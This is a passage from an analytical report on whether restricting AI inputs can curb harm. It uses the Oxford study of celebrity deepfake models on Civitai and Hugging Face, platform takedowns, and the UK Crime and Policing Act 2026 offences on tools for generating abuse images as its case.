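OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they chose a service that makes it easy to switch models. The figures leave out a bank that buys directly from Anthropic or a laboratory that runs GLM-5.2 on its own chips. They also count tokens, so a cheap model that sorts millions of emails outweighs an expensive one that solves a few hard problems. Some Chinese models are closed, so the share of tokens used by Chinese models isn't the same as the share used by open models.

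Download counts can overstate how many people use a model. National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads, but one automated system can download the same file thousands of times, and many people never use what they download.

Weekly figures for individual customers would be more informative. If more foreign companies than American ones switched to open models after 12 June, and kept using them after Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the order would be a likely cause. The comparison would still be imperfect because Anthropic cut off Americans too. On the public evidence, the order may have sped up a shift that price and better open models had already started, but nobody has shown by how much.

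Customers who moved may face government restrictions again. Dawn quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, who expected China to restrict open models too if they became as capable as Mythos. China's draft export rules followed in October. Companies can keep the models they have already downloaded, but they depend on developers to publish new ones.

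## Harmful models that need little computing power

Making sexual images of a real person without their consent doesn't require rare knowledge, private data or a cluster of chips. Capable image generators are free to download, hobbyists have published ways to adapt them, and most people's photographs are on social media. This makes the problem a hard test for restricting inputs. Unlike other risks, it also provides evidence of how such restrictions work in practice, because the harm is already common and several companies have tried to cut off access.

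### A count of deepfake models

A deepfake is a realistic artificial image of an identifiable person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted the models that make such images. Most of these models are small add-ons to a general image generator, fine-tuned on pictures of one person. Anyone who downloads one can make any number of new pictures of that person.

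The researchers started with Civitai, a popular site for sharing customised image generators. They collected records of every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", from the site's launch in November 2022 to the end of 2024. People had downloaded these 34,439 models about 14.9 million times.

The team then went through 15,349 versions of the open-weight image generators Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged from names and descriptions that about 2,080 were meant to depict real people, and 96% of these depicted women. Most of the women in the most popular celebrity models were actresses or singers, but one of the tagged models depicted an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers.

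The researchers didn't generate any images, for ethical reasons, so they couldn't determine how many of the models produce sexual images or how often people use them for this. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags. The count also leaves out models that people made at home or shared privately.

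Making a model of this kind takes only a small collection of photographs and a short session on a good home computer, according to the uploaders and the tutorials they followed. Even an hour on a data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second comes to only 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. That is about 70 million times less than 10^26 FLOP, so a compute threshold can't cover it.

### Which premises fail

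The case for restricting an input depends on four premises: a harmful system needs the input, few people hold it, people who would misuse the input won't soon get it or a substitute, and the benefits of the delay outweigh the drawbacks of the restriction.

A hobbyist needs somebody else's image generator, because training one from scratch takes far more computing power than a home computer has. But many people already have copies, and anyone else can download one. The second and third premises are therefore false for general image generators, and the first is true but no longer useful.

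Restricting access still does little harm to honest users if it targets models with few lawful uses. Withdrawing a general image generator would hurt illustrators and researchers as well as abusers, because it has many lawful uses. A model fine-tuned on one woman's photographs without her consent has very few, so a website that deletes it takes almost nothing from honest users, while leaving it up adds substantially to the risk she faces.

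The third premise is also more plausible for these specialised models than you would expect from how little computing power they need, because most people who use them don't make them. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the celebrity models on Civitai, one of which was responsible for 975, and the average was about 5,300 downloads per uploader. One person may download many models, so downloads don't equal users, but the figure shows how much a small group of makers supplied. Some people who can no longer find a finished model will give up rather than learn to make one or look for another source.

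### Whether deepfake software was inevitable

David Gray Widder and colleagues interviewed contributors to an open-source deepfake project for *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022). The contributors could set rules for their own project, but an open-source licence lets anyone copy the code and use it elsewhere. According to the summary in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025), strict rules could lead to copies that the original team had no control over. Widder and colleagues also found a belief among the contributors that the technology was inevitable, which makes one developer's decision to stop seem pointless.

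The belief that such software would exist anyway is probably right. In June 2019 an anonymous programmer released DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, and withdrew it within days after an outcry. By then other people had copies, and GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, deleted several versions that users had posted. In 2020 the security company Sensity found a free service on the messaging app Telegram that appeared to run on the same code. Its users had publicly shared fake nudes of about 100,000 women.

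But the amount of abuse can still change once the software exists. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month the company Black Forest Labs published Flux, and reached almost 2,400 a month by December. Hawkins and colleagues think Flux made deepfakes easier to produce. Stable Diffusion was already available, and another company might have published something like Flux a few months later. Withholding Flux therefore wouldn't have ended the practice, but it would probably have meant fewer celebrity models in 2024.

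The choice of website seems to matter too. Of the Flux models in the study, 35% of those on Civitai depicted real people, compared with 14.5% on Hugging Face. For Stable Diffusion models, the figures were 11% and 0.3%. Hugging Face's rules prohibited content published without the consent of the people in it. Civitai's narrower rule covered the sample pictures on a model's page but not what the model could produce. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the rules, since the Civitai sample contained only the small add-ons that people most often use for deepfakes, and the two sites attract different users. Still, a gap this large suggests that what websites and contributors do makes some difference.

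### Where companies can still restrict access

A maker of deepfakes may need no company's permission, but most users rely on several companies to find, get and pay for a tool.

**Model-sharing sites.** Civitai enforced its ban on photorealistic depictions of children much more strictly than its other rules. Hawkins and colleagues found no model on the site that was designed to make them. Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse images, and was removing five to ten models a month. People who make such models usually trade them in more private places, so the models' absence from Civitai isn't evidence that they are rare. But it does show that a large site can keep out a category of model when it tries.

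Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites could ask for evidence of consent before hosting a model of a real person, and could ban repeat offenders. With so few prolific uploaders, banning a few dozen accounts might remove a large share of the supply, though banned users can open new accounts.

Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai went further in May 2025 and banned all models of real people. The celebrity models in the Oxford study had received only about $1,500 in tips in total, so cutting off their makers' income would have achieved little. But the site couldn't easily run its business without card payments, so payment companies could force it to change, whereas thousands of unpaid hobbyists would have ignored the same pressure.

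Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had saved models before the ban and put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, about 15% of the number that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai at the end of 2024. The two counts used different methods, and other copies may be on sites that nobody has searched. Removal seems to have made many of the models harder to find without destroying them. Nobody has measured whether people made fewer images of the women depicted as a result.

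**Code hosts.** GitHub can delete a program but not the copies on its users' computers, as it found with DeepNude. Deletion still deprives beginners of the instructions, bug fixes and advice that usually accompany a project. That loss is less of a barrier than it was in 2019, because an AI system can now help a beginner with unfamiliar code.

**App stores.** Apps that undress people in photographs let users do so without running a model themselves, and Google and Apple control most app distribution. Both companies ban these apps, but in January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, reported finding 55 in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Apple removed 28 after the group complained. Developers often describe the apps as ordinary photo editors, so reviewers have to test them rather than rely on their descriptions.

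**Search engines.** Google said in 2024 that changes to its rankings had reduced people's exposure to explicit images by more than 70% on searches for fake pictures of a named person. The figure is the company's own and concerns finished images more than the tools that make them. The images remain online, but a victim's employer or classmates are less likely to come across them.

Companies that provide less visible services can also shut a site down. The largest website for sexual deepfakes closed in May 2025. Its operators said that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn and that they had lost data. The site's forum, where makers exchanged advice and took commissions, is harder to rebuild than a collection of files.

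### The UK offence of possessing an image generator

Once a model is on someone's computer, these companies can do nothing about it. The United Kingdom has decided to make some models illegal to possess. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence concerning tools that generate child sexual abuse images in England and Wales, with similar offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland. It would be a crime to make or adapt "a thing for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of," such images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so a file of weights counts. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

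AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were already illegal to make, possess or share, but the fine-tuned models that produced them were not, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The factsheet describes offenders who trained models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child and sold the models to others. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, discovered one web page linking to models of 128 named victims.

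The government says the offence isn't aimed at AI developers. The wording fits this, because a general image generator isn't made or adapted for producing abuse images, even if someone could misuse it for that. But the offence will cover less of the problem if general models become good enough that offenders no longer need to adapt them. Prosecutors would then have to rely on the older laws against the images themselves. A court may also struggle to tell what somebody adapted a model for, since inspecting the weights doesn't show this. The training pictures, the file's name and the owner's messages would probably be better evidence.

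A person has a defence if they had no reason to suspect what the model was, or if they received it without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. A website isn't liable for a model that a user uploaded without its knowledge if it removes the file promptly after finding out. A possession offence can strengthen the removals described above, because once the police or a charity has warned a website about a model, the website risks prosecution if it doesn't delete the file.

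Since 2015 it has been an offence to possess a "paedophile manual", meaning an item that contains advice or guidance about sexually abusing children. That law left out guidance on making artificial images. The Internet Watch Foundation found such guides circulating in 2023, and section 75 of the Act also extends the offence to advice about creating child sexual abuse images. Almost anyone could work out or copy this knowledge, so the restriction can't keep it scarce, but it allows the police to prosecute someone for having a guide.

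Strict possession laws can also obstruct people trying to make models safer. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) explains that developers couldn't test whether their models would produce abuse images, because producing one, even in a test, would have been a crime. The Act lets ministers authorise organisations to run these tests, and the department gave AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation as examples. According to the factsheet, the power also covers possessing the illegal generators for an appropriate purpose. Separate defences protect the intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom, and anyone who can prove they were acting to prevent or investigate crime. An academic who downloaded a model without authorisation, out of curiosity about how it works, would be taking a serious risk.

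The testing power lets developers check their models but doesn't require them to. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to do more.

Parliament has treated tools for making sexual images of adults differently. The table shows the position in England and Wales.

| Act | Images of children | Images of adults without consent |
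|---|---|---|
| Creating an image | Already illegal | Illegal since 6 February 2026 |
| Making or supplying a tool | Up to five years; not in force on 25 August 2026 | Up to three years; in force since 29 June 2026 |
| Possessing a tool | Up to five years; not in force on 25 August 2026 | Not covered |
| Possessing instructions | Covered by section 75; not in force on 25 August 2026 | Not covered |

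Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026) gives the date on which creating an intimate image of an adult without consent became a crime, and reports that requesting one became a crime on the same day. A supplier of a tool for making such images of adults can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without consent. Since June, social media platforms and search engines have also had to be able to remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours, along with any copies they identify.

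The offence of possessing a tool for making images of children will not take effect until ministers bring it into force by regulations, and the version of the Act dated 25 August 2026 still marked it as not in force. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the government is introducing the Act in stages. The guide lists "purported intimate image generators" among the provisions already in force, but those are tools for making images of adults.

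When the offence starts, it will deter only people who think the police might find the model. Making AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse was illegal in both 2024 and 2025, yet the Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 of them in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Some of the rise may reflect where the charity looked, but the threat of prison didn't keep the numbers down.

Finding a model is also harder than finding an image. The Act provides for border officers to make a traveller unlock a phone or laptop if they reasonably suspect that it holds abuse images. A scan takes about 15 seconds but detects only images already in a police database, so it would miss a newly generated one. Officers would also miss the model that made it unless something else on the device led to a full search.
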